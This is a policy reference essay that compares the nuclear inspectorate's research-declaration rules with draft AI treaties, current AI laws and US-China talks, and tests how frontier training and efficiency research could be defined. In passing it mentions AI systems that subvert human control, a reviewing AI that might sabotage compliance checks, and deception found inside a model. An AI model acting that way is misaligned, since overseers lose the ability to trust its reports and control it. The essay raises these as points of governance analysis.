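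Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026. In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American group that follows Iran's programme, complained that the IAEA was not reporting the condition of known centrifuge manufacturing sites, including one at Karaj that had been hit in both years. The Board had asked for information on Iran's stocks of centrifuges and related equipment in November 2025. A year later inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month an Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

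The IAEA would now find it very hard to detect a project the size of the P-2 contract, which involved one private company and seven rotors. The agency receives no research declarations from Iran and cannot ask for complementary access there. It would depend on informants, foreign intelligence or a careless purchase abroad. Purchases and former officials also exposed much of the P-2 work.

### Why a quiet record proves little

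Since 2004 there has been no comparable public case about undeclared research without nuclear material, but outsiders can infer little from this about how well the clause works. Public cases would be rare if states declared their projects and the IAEA settled most questions through confidential letters. They would also be rare if the clause were failing, because a team that handled no uranium and published nothing would leave little for anyone to find.

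A quiet record is weak evidence that no state had a secret project. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a quiet record were 95 percent if no state had such a project and 90 percent if several did. Two quiet decades would then raise the odds that there were none by only about 6 percent. The true chances are unknown but probably close to each other, since even the P-2 work emerged only during an exceptional investigation that already had the Board's attention.

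The clause may also have deterred some projects or led governments to stop work they did not want to declare, but neither effect would appear in a Board report. It would help to know how often the IAEA questions a research entry and how often the state then corrects it or adds a missing project, but no such figures appear to be public.

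## What AI research have draft agreements and laws tried to cover?

Researchers have drafted treaties that would cover AI research, but mainly to stop the most dangerous kinds. The laws now in force cover models, accidents and safety measures more than research projects.

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its staff believe that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Another version accompanies *If Anyone Builds It,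 Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### Limits on training

The draft first bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Developers were already exceeding these limits in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

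Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Before a run started, the developer's government would have to report it to the coalition's technical body, along with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A hobbyist would be unlikely to reach 10²² FLOP by accident, because a run that size takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

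The inspectors would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. A list of permitted techniques excludes every new method until someone adds it, whereas the closed list in Article 18.a can miss a new subject.

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report, however, and much research happens at that scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the methods used in two leading models had needed less than 8 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Training reports alone would not cover that work, so the draft also restricts research directly.

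### Why the draft restricts research as well

A limit on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could build it without reporting anything.

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, alone reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start. Scher and colleagues write that they are "not excited" about restricting research, but that capabilities would keep rising if only computation were limited.

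### The categories of restricted research

The book version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, lists five categories:

- better methods for creating frontier models, or methods that make AI more efficient to develop or use
- ways of training a model across many separate sites, or on widely available consumer hardware
- approaches to AI beyond machine learning, the family of methods in which computers learn from data
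- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Some of these categories are meant to protect the monitoring system. If developers could spread a large run across thousands of home computers, inspectors would have no data centre to visit. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

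An international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. A government could allow controlled research, but would have to monitor it and let the office review it. Banned research would be illegal everywhere in the coalition. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it, and would have to stop companies and universities from doing it. Neither version specifies which research would be controlled and which banned, so a scientist who read Article VIII would know her project was restricted but not whether she could continue it.

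The two versions differ in several other ways.

| | Book version | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Five | Four; other approaches to AI count only if they would advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Better training methods | Any improvement in capability or efficiency | Those that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
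| Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in Article VIII | Exempt if it does not advance general capabilities |
| Who approves lasting changes to the boundary | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless it extends the period | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
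| List of approved techniques | None | Required for runs above 10²² FLOP |

The paper's wording is narrower. It is also closer to the nuclear clause in one respect, because it exempts particular applications, much as Article 18.a exempts medical and other uses. But the words "significantly" and "dramatically" add a question of degree that the nuclear definition doesn't have. A laboratory working on centrifuges must declare the project however small the improvement it expects, while one working on training methods would have to predict how well they would work before it knew whether the paper's rule applied.

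### Who would move the boundary

In both versions, the Research Controls office interprets the categories and answers researchers' questions about them. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the agency can change the boundary immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the paper, the council initially consists of the United States and China. In *Article III* of the If Anyone Builds It version, the council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and it decides by majority if they cannot all agree within 24 hours.

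The seven areas in Article 18.a are much harder to change. A field that moves as fast as AI probably needs the quicker procedure, but that procedure would be hard on researchers, because a team could begin a lawful project in March and find in April that it was banned.

One critic, who welcomed the attempt to restrict such research, summed up Article VIII as setting up a committee to decide what counts as research towards general AI, and then banning that research. The critic argued that the committee would face strong pressure to permit more, and could easily pretend to have found a good boundary when it had not. The critic's alternatives included requiring researchers to declare a specific task that is not too broad, such as predicting how proteins interact. One of the draft's authors replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple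 of months on them.

Which research to restrict is still an open question. In June 2026 Scher examined how inspectors could verify restrictions on research, but he treated this question as outside the scope of his paper. In defense of MIRI's draft, the Additional Protocol also left much to later guidance, and the IAEA did not properly explain what "specifically related" meant until 2004. But mistakes under the Protocol had minor consequences, because officials could correct a declaration later. Under MIRI's draft, a researcher who misjudged whether their work was restricted might have committed a crime, and Scher thinks the penalties could include prison.

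### Registering research plans in advance

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms includes the AI proposal closest to a research declaration. He suggests that organisations and researchers whose permitted work resembles banned research should register their plans with the verification authorities, who would review them. AI software could do much of the screening to keep delays short. His precedents are the US ethics boards that review experiments on people and the US registration of clinical trials.

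Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, since a team that had misunderstood the rules would find out before it started. It would also make excuses harder, because anyone caught doing banned research would either have registered it and been approved by mistake, or have evaded the register, itself a flagrant violation. The main difficulty, in his view, is that nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to. He lists the idea seventh of twelve measures for known organisations, in rough order of priority, and does not include it among the mechanisms he considers especially useful.

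A registered plan and an Article 2.a.(i) entry would serve different purposes, though both would describe a project in general terms and identify who was responsible for it.

| | Article 2.a.(i) | Scher's pre-registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The state | The organisation or researcher |
| When | In an annual update, sometimes more than a year after the work starts | Before the work starts |
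| What the recipient can do | Ask questions and sometimes visit | Screen out banned projects |
| Most sensitive research | Lawful, and the state should declare it | Banned, so nobody would knowingly register it |

The last row matters most. Ruritania, for example, can tell the IAEA about its laser project without asking permission or admitting wrongdoing, so an honest state's declaration should include its most worrying research. A register kept to enforce a ban would contain only work that the people doing it believed or hoped was permitted. It could still help inspectors by showing what the well-known laboratories claimed to be doing, so that they could notice when a laboratory's code or experiments did not match. But it would not give them an overall picture of a country's most advanced research, which is much of what the IAEA wants from the nuclear clause.

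The nuclear system can require only information about research because other rules cover the weapons and the material for them. MIRI's drafters want to stop the research because they do not trust any later control to work. Someone who shared their view of the danger would consider declarations alone inadequate, but a government that was less sure could use them to learn more before deciding whether to restrict anything.

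### Proposals to declare without banning

In an appendix to MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to the treaty. In the first stage, the United States and China would track AI hardware, chips and research, and make "limited declarations of such data", but would not yet have agreed to stop any research. This is the nearest equivalent to Article 2.a.(i) in these drafts, since the two states would tell each other about research that both could continue. But Scher and colleagues give the idea only a couple of lines, and do not explain which research the states would declare, how much they would reveal or how anyone would check the declarations.

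In the second stage, the two countries would confidentially disclose to each other every year the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, but not the algorithms. They would also notify each other before major training runs. Research comes up again only in the third stage, when the countries begin to negotiate restrictions. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft keeps the early tracking of research but replaces the declarations with a vaguer reference to "limited transparency and information sharing".

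An older draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above 10²¹. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that makes AI more capable or cheaper to develop, but none of its main obligations requires states to restrict or declare research on such improvements. States would report large concentrations of advanced chips. They would also review the thresholds at least once a year to account for improving algorithms.

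More recent proposals ask companies to report to their own governments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worry that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress very sharply. Their co-authors include people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. They want governments to consider requiring standardised reports, which could cover:

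- how much of a company's research AI systems do
- how fast its algorithms are becoming more efficient
- how it divides research spending between staff, computation for experiments and computation for AI systems that do research
- how staff oversee those AI systems, and any incidents involving them

This would be a duty to report without a ban, and it would cover algorithmic-efficiency research. But the reports would give indicators only for a whole company. A government might learn that a developer had halved the computation it needed for a given result, without learning which team had done it, where or for what purpose. The IAEA can compare a declared project with published papers, but it would be hard to do the same with such a figure. The figure would measure progress, though, which nuclear research declarations do badly, so it would complement a list of projects.

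*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) goes further in protecting companies. It suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. The measures it considers promising for such reporting include how developers distribute their computation and how often AI systems subvert human control. An industry-wide total would reveal little about any one company's methods, but if it changed suddenly, officials would not know which company to ask.

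*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with particular attention to progress in automating AI research. The reports are meant partly to help a government know when to start restraining AI development. None of these three proposals calls for a list of research projects, or for governments to pass one to an international body.

### What current laws require

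Existing laws cover even less research. Chan and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that mandatory reporting frameworks either do not adequately cover the use of AI in companies' internal research or do not specify which indicators to report.

The European Union's AI Act broadly exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before a company puts it on the market or into service. It is less clear whether the Act covers a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Its duties for general-purpose models cover matters such as documentation, risk assessment and serious incidents.

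The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet those duties, comes closer to covering research. As *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, signatories must write a report on each covered model, with a high-level description of the techniques they intend to use to develop it further over the next six months. They must also describe how they use the model to develop other models. The first requirement resembles a research plan with roughly the level of detail that the IAEA expects. But it applies only to work on a particular model, so a team looking for a better way to train the next model from scratch might have nothing to report. If the EU removed the link to an existing model and required the location and purpose of the work, the report would look much more like an Article 2.a.(i) entry.

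California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest must also publish their safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries could mention a model that was doing AI research, but only because of the risk it posed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety frameworks and incidents. Neither law requires developers to list their research projects.

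A rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have covered more. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP or planned one within six months, or if they had or planned a very large computing cluster. The reports would have covered security measures, safety test results, and current and planned activities related to developing powerful models, and would probably have included some research. But a laboratory that developed a much more efficient method on a small cluster, with no plan for a large run, would have had nothing to report.

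The department based the proposal on an executive order by President Biden. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), he signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release. In September 2026 he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it would cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Both arrangements concern models or safeguards.

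Lawmakers have practical reasons to focus on models. A model has an owner, usually a release date, and a training run whose size the developer can estimate, so a legislature can specify fairly precisely when a duty begins. That is harder for a research project, which may start as a conversation between two engineers and change direction several times in a month.

### Talks between the United States and China

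International talks have so far concentrated on accidents. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to work out how to notify each other of incidents, but not to agree on comprehensive rules for AI. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he expected a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month to advance the dialogue. None of these accounts mentions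 exchanging information about research projects.

The United Nations does not collect such information either. Its scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025, assesses existing research and cannot require states to declare what their laboratories are doing.

Even the incident channel would need domestic reporting rules that both countries may still lack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. Research declarations would need similar rules, and the information would be harder to collect because a government may not know that a research project exists until someone reports it, whereas an accident may come to light without a report.

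## Could frontier training research be defined tightly enough to declare?

Much frontier training research could probably be defined tightly enough to declare, if a clause covered only work for the largest models and required only a short description. The hardest cases are methods that work on models of any size, and safety research that changes how a model learns.

The difficulties are easier to see with a text to test. No government or institute has proposed the following clause, which is an illustration written for this reference on the pattern of Article 18.a:

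> *Frontier training research* means activities specifically related to any process or system development aspect, for use in developing a covered model, of (a) pre-training methods, (b) reinforcement learning and other post-training methods, (c) training data and training environments, or (d) automation of AI research. It does not include theoretical or basic scientific research, research on medical, scientific or industrial applications, or research that only measures or explains how models behave. A *covered model* is a general-purpose AI model that a developer has trained, is training or plans to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting pre-training and post-training together.

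Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training then adapts the model for use. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces behavior that scores well. A training environment is the software that sets the tasks and scores the results. "Automation of AI research" means building AI systems that plan, run or interpret experiments on other AI systems.

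California's SB 53 uses the same figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as a standard that has emerged for additional scrutiny. The figure would belong in an annex, which would be easier to amend than the definition, as in the IAEA's model text. The list of activities omits chip design and would miss a new approach to AI that did not depend on large training runs.

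### Eight projects

The IAEA's two questions need little adaptation for AI research. Would the research have a direct application if it succeeded? If so, would that application relate directly, wholly or in part, to a listed activity for a covered model?

Some of the projects in the table need explanation. In a scaling-law study, researchers train a series of small models to predict how a larger one will perform. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training. Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a model. A kernel is a small program that makes a chip carry out one kind of calculation efficiently.

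| Project | Direct application? | Listed activity for a covered model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law study for a planned run | Yes, it helps to set the model's size | Yes, pre-training | Declare |
| Reinforcement-learning environment for coding | Yes, a model will practise in it | Yes, if a frontier developer builds or orders it | Declare, but unclear for a supplier with many customers |
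| New optimizer tested on small models | Yes, it could make training cheaper | Only if someone means to use it in a covered model | Unclear |
| Interpretability study | Usually not | Not unless the findings will change training | Usually exempt |
| Safety evaluation | Yes, it informs a decision on release | No, it only measures | Exempt, unless the test becomes training material |
| Chip kernel | Yes, it speeds up calculations | Perhaps, since the list covers methods but does not mention the software beneath them | Unclear |
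| Small model for reading medical scans | Yes, diagnosis | No | Exempt |
| Theory paper on why large models learn | No | No | Exempt |

The scaling-law study is the easiest to classify. It makes a recommendation for one particular training run, so the people doing it must know that someone is planning that run. It is the AI equivalent of the feasibility studies that the IAEA wants states to declare. The theory paper and the medical model are also easy to classify, because the paper has no direct application and the model is far too small.

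A supplier of coding environments may not know how large its customers' models are, so the clause could place the duty on the buyer, who does.

The kernel is an unclear case only because of the wording. A faster kernel doesn't change the training method, but it lets the same chips complete more training in a month, and the company may also use it to serve customers. The IAEA counts work that improves an existing process, so by analogy a kernel written for a covered model's training would probably count. Officials could settle this with one line of guidance, but they would find the optimizer much harder to classify.

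### Methods with no fixed use

When a team starts testing aircraft carbon fibre for use in a centrifuge, the test itself shows that the purpose has changed. Early tests of an optimizer don't reveal the purpose of the research, because researchers would run the same test on a small language model whether they hoped to improve a phone's keyboard or the next frontier model.

Researchers starting work on a new optimizer, for example, often don't know whether a frontier developer will use it. Scher cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at larger scales. He also cites a finding that several of the most important algorithmic advances give different benefits at different scales.

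The IAEA tells states to assume that the research will succeed, but this doesn't help much here, because a successful optimizer could be useful in almost any training run. Every paper on optimizers would have to be declared if a possible use were enough. If only a planned use counted, as the IAEA's example of reaction rates suggests, most of this work wouldn't have to be declared until a frontier developer adopted it.

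Requiring a planned use seems the better choice, because adoption leaves a record. Testing an idea at scale takes a lot of computation, so someone at the company has to approve it. The clause could make the work declarable once that approval is given. The declaration would then come after the discovery, and a method developed entirely on small models could remain undeclared until the company approved a large-scale test.

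### Safety research that changes training

Safety research and capability research often use the same methods. Researchers who wanted AI systems to follow human intentions did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. The method also made chatbots far more useful, and companies adopted it as a standard part of post-training.

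Some proposals for slowing AI development depend on distinguishing capability research from safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The paper includes a rule from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would reserve minimum shares of computation for customers and for published safety research (70 and 25 percent in the group's example). Gan notes that a regulator would have to observe how the company classifies its computation to enforce the rule. A company under such a rule would gain by calling ordinary post-training "safety research". An exemption for safety research in a declaration clause would create a weaker incentive to do the same, since the label would spare the company only some paperwork and unwelcome questions.

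The IAEA avoided this problem by treating most nuclear safety research as part of developing the process it relates to. The same reasoning suggests that a state should declare any research meant to change how a covered model is trained, whatever the motive. Research that only measures or explains would stay exempt, which is why the illustrative clause contains the word "only".

An evaluation that checks whether a model will help someone make a weapon is therefore exempt. If the developer then trains the next model on the same questions, that work is post-training and belongs in the declaration. A study that finds signs of deception inside a model is also exempt, but a project to train the deception away is not.

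This rule would require safety teams at frontier developers to declare much of their work. That is tolerable when a declaration means writing a paragraph a year. Under a ban such as the one MIRI proposes, the same rule would stop some of the research that might make models safer, so the drafters would need a finer distinction.

### What to tie the definition to

The illustrative clause defines research mainly by its purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe. AI research has few physical signs comparable to a pump that resists uranium hexafluoride. A clause could instead define the research by the size of the experiment, the organisation doing the work, or a connection to a particular training programme.

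An experiment's size is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to importance. Barnett found in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that researchers can develop many of the methods in leading models on a few chips. A rule based on size would also cover large experiments that repeat well-known methods.

Defining research by organisation would be simple to administer, because a company would know whether it was on the list. Scher uses the term "high-risk organizations" for those, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that are relatively likely to do restricted research because their permitted work is similar or because they have the expertise and resources. The number of people involved is manageable. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, compared with about 70,000 people who attend the leading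 AI conferences. But this definition would cover a lot of company work that has nothing to do with training, and it could miss a university group that invents an important method.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". But it was advising on which companies a law should regulate, where a mistake would be more serious than an unnecessary entry in a declaration.

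Defining research by its connection to a named training programme is closer to how developers organise their work. A company plans a frontier model well in advance, and it creates documents as it assigns staff, reserves chips and decides which methods to include. A state could declare the programme once, give it a reference number, and list the research that feeds into it. However, this definition could miss exploratory research that begins before any programme exists, and a company could avoid declaring a research group's work by keeping the group formally separate from all its models.

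A combination would probably work best. If a company had a covered model, the clause could treat all its research in the four listed areas as research for that model, unless the company could show otherwise. Anyone else's research would become declarable only when such a company paid for it or adopted it. The new optimizer would be declarable from the start at OpenAI, but not at a university until a frontier developer adopted it. Purpose would still matter for the exemptions, but the definition would no longer depend on it alone.

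### Critics of compute thresholds

Declaring frontier training research would require a line between covered models and the rest, and there is no agreement on where to draw it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four give figures, and their thresholds for banning training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

Some critics reject fixed thresholds altogether. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A model can become more capable by using more computation when it answers questions, which a training threshold does not count. A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's outputs,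 or train an existing model further, typically with less than 1 percent of the original computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that different kinds of model need very different amounts of computation, and that training computation does not indicate how widely people will use a model. It advises against using training computation as the only measure.

Defenders concede that the measure is indirect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it pragmatic, because computation is countable, frontier training needs a lot of it, and regulators can act early. Because methods improve, the paper would let regulators revise the figure quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stresses that the burden is light, because in 2025 only a few companies could carry out frontier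 training runs, and each did so once or twice a year. A developer can also estimate the size of a run before it begins, but not the model's dangers.

The critics' case is strongest against a threshold that decides which models are dangerous. A threshold in a declaration clause would only have to identify the main developers whose research is worth knowing about. A mistake would mean a missing or unnecessary entry, which officials could correct the following year.

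A fixed compute threshold would become outdated. Better methods would let developers train capable models using less compute than the threshold, and cheaper chips would lead more ordinary companies to exceed it. The parties would need to review the threshold every year.

Further training of an existing model is a harder problem. Suppose a company downloads a publicly released covered model and improves it with a new reinforcement-learning method. If the clause counted the original developer's computation, it would also cover thousands of small firms that adapt such models for customer service, but if it didn't, a serious post-training laboratory could avoid declaring its work. A separate, lower threshold for post-training would help. Of the four texts that give figures, only MIRI's draft sets a numerical limit on post-training.

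### How consistently can people or software sort research?

No published study appears to have tested whether people agree on which AI projects such a clause would cover. The closest evidence comes from attempts to classify published papers, mostly using language models.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) used two language models to classify AI papers by whether ethics or safety motivated them, a question much like the purpose test. The models agreed on 85 percent of the papers. But 77 percent of the papers passed, and two models that pass most papers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That implies the models would have agreed on about 72 percent of the papers by chance alone. A different measure, less affected by such lopsided samples, gave 0.79.

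People then reviewed 34 of the disagreements and sided with the study's main model in 29. Most of these disagreements therefore seem to have been mistakes by the other model, which better instructions can reduce. Some differences would remain, because classifications can define "safety" differently. When the study compared its results with another classification of papers from overlapping venues, the labels for ethics matched closely, but the other classification had a broader safety category that included robustness and explainability. *Whose Safety?* calls the scope of "safety" a definitional choice. A declaration clause would have to define that scope, or each company would choose its own definition.

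Broad subject categories seem easier. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sets out a taxonomy of what language models can do, and three models applied it to a pool of 31,505 papers. Two cognitive scientists reviewed a sample of 50, and agreement between raters on the broad domain reached a kappa of 0.70. But the taxonomy sorts papers by the ability they study. A paper on mathematical reasoning might present a new training method or only a new test, which the clause would treat differently.

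*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gave seven language models the same instructions for sorting 186 claims from interpretability research. The models were more consistent in classifying the type of method behind a claim (0.66 on a scale similar to kappa) than the strength of its wording (0.56, below the preset target of 0.6). The gap is small, but it suggests that a clause should depend more on what a team does than on how it describes its aims.

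A project would be harder to classify than a finished paper in one respect, because its purpose and results may not be settled yet, but the company can ask the people doing the work. A useful and inexpensive test would be to give staff at several developers a draft clause and the same hundred project descriptions, and see where they disagree.

### What is a project when AI agents do the work?

The IAEA asks for descriptions at the "programme or project level", which assumes that people divide their research into projects. Suppose an engineer tells a group of AI agents to reduce the cost of training a planned model. Overnight, the agents run 400 experiments on optimizers, data and network designs, abandon most of them and pursue nine. The company could count this as one project, nine or 400.

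In June 2026 Scher wrote that frontier developers were working to automate the labour of their engineers and researchers, although people remained important in the process. He expects the balance to shift substantially towards AI within several years. He thinks AI systems will probably be doing a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect.

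Declaring each experiment separately would overwhelm whoever received the declarations, and could reveal the method. A more sensible unit is the objective a person set, together with the computing budget they approved. The 400 experiments would then be one project, "reducing the cost of pre-training for the next model". If agents began to choose the objectives as well, a manager would still be responsible for deciding how many chips the company gave them.

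Agents may also find things outside their objective. For example, one trying to improve a medical model might find a better way to train any model. The company could treat the finding as a new project once it allocated computation to testing it in a covered model, which is also when a method from outside the company would become declarable.

In some ways, AI agents' work might be easier to classify than people's, because agents can log every experiment. Scher suggests that AI software could review a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what is relevant to compliance. Similar software could match experiments to declared objectives. Scher warns that the reviewing AI might be tricked or try to sabotage the checks. A company that wrote its own review software would also be checking its own compliance.

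*The Closing Window* argues that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could automate AI research. A duty placed on the company and tied to its computing budget would be less affected, because it applies whether people or AI agents run the experiments.

The illustrative list's item on automating AI research, however, could be read too broadly. Because much of AI research is software engineering, as Gan points out, almost any improvement in a model's coding ability helps to automate AI research "in part", and a literal reading would cover every coding assistant. The drafters could limit the item to systems that a developer builds or adapts specifically to do AI research. This would lose little coverage, because work to improve a covered model's coding would still be declarable as post-training.

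## Could algorithmic-efficiency research be defined tightly enough to declare?

Algorithmic-efficiency research aims to reach the same capability with less computation, and a clause could define it that way in one sentence. Deciding which projects are worth declaring is harder, because researchers make many first discoveries with a handful of chips, and almost everyone who trains models tries to save computation. For everyone except the main developers, the most workable rule is probably to require a declaration once a team tests a method at a larger scale.

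### What counts as an efficiency gain

Researchers express an improvement as a ratio, at equal capability:

> efficiency gain = computation needed before ÷ computation needed after

If a model that used to take 10²⁴ FLOP to train now takes 2.5 × 10²³, the efficiency gain is 4. The same method can give a different gain at a different scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats the gain as a function f(C), where C is the FLOP the old method uses. The new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C) FLOP.

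The result depends on which computation one counts. FlashAttention, a way of organising calculations on a chip, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so by this formula its gain is 1. The formula can also overstate the gain from distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training computation. That is a gain of about 33 if one ignores the computation used to train the larger model, but no gain if one includes it.

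The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. These models gain about 63 percent in efficiency each year relative to the LSTM, the usual design for language models before the transformer. They show no yearly progress relative to ordinary transformers, because their advantage stays constant at twofold.

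A clause could avoid these disputes by describing the aim of the research instead of the size of the gain. It might cover work intended to reduce the computation or chip time needed to train or run a model of a given capability. Researchers would then not have to predict a gain in advance, which MIRI's draft would require. Setting a minimum gain would also exclude a lot of useful work, since most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold improvement. The gains also did not simply multiply when changes were combined, since one set that should have given 21.7× by multiplication gave 7.9× in practice.

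The clause would have to cover work on training data as well as algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of seven published training recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over that period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. A clause that covered only "algorithms" would have missed most of the gain they measured, though they warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which can better tolerate poor text.

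### How fast is efficiency improving?

For some time the standard estimate was about threefold a year, the rate that MIRI's draft uses. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives that study's range of roughly two- to sixfold. But the data predate developers' heavy reliance on reinforcement learning, and later estimates differ widely.

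*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many benchmarks on one scale to compare models of different ages. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, draws a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four earlier estimates, giving most weight to one based on the falling cost of running models.

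| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× on updated data | Statistical model |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 2× to 50× across model families | Statistical model |
| The same study's direct check | About 10× | 2× to 400× | Comparison of individual models |
| MIRI | 16× or 60×, depending on how one averages | 2× to 200× for the next year | Trend lines at fixed capability |
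| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Sensitive to the extrapolation | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× | Small experiments |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | Weighted average of four estimates |
| Epoch AI | About 10× | 2× to 50× | Author's judgement of the evidence |

Company insiders have given figures within this range. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

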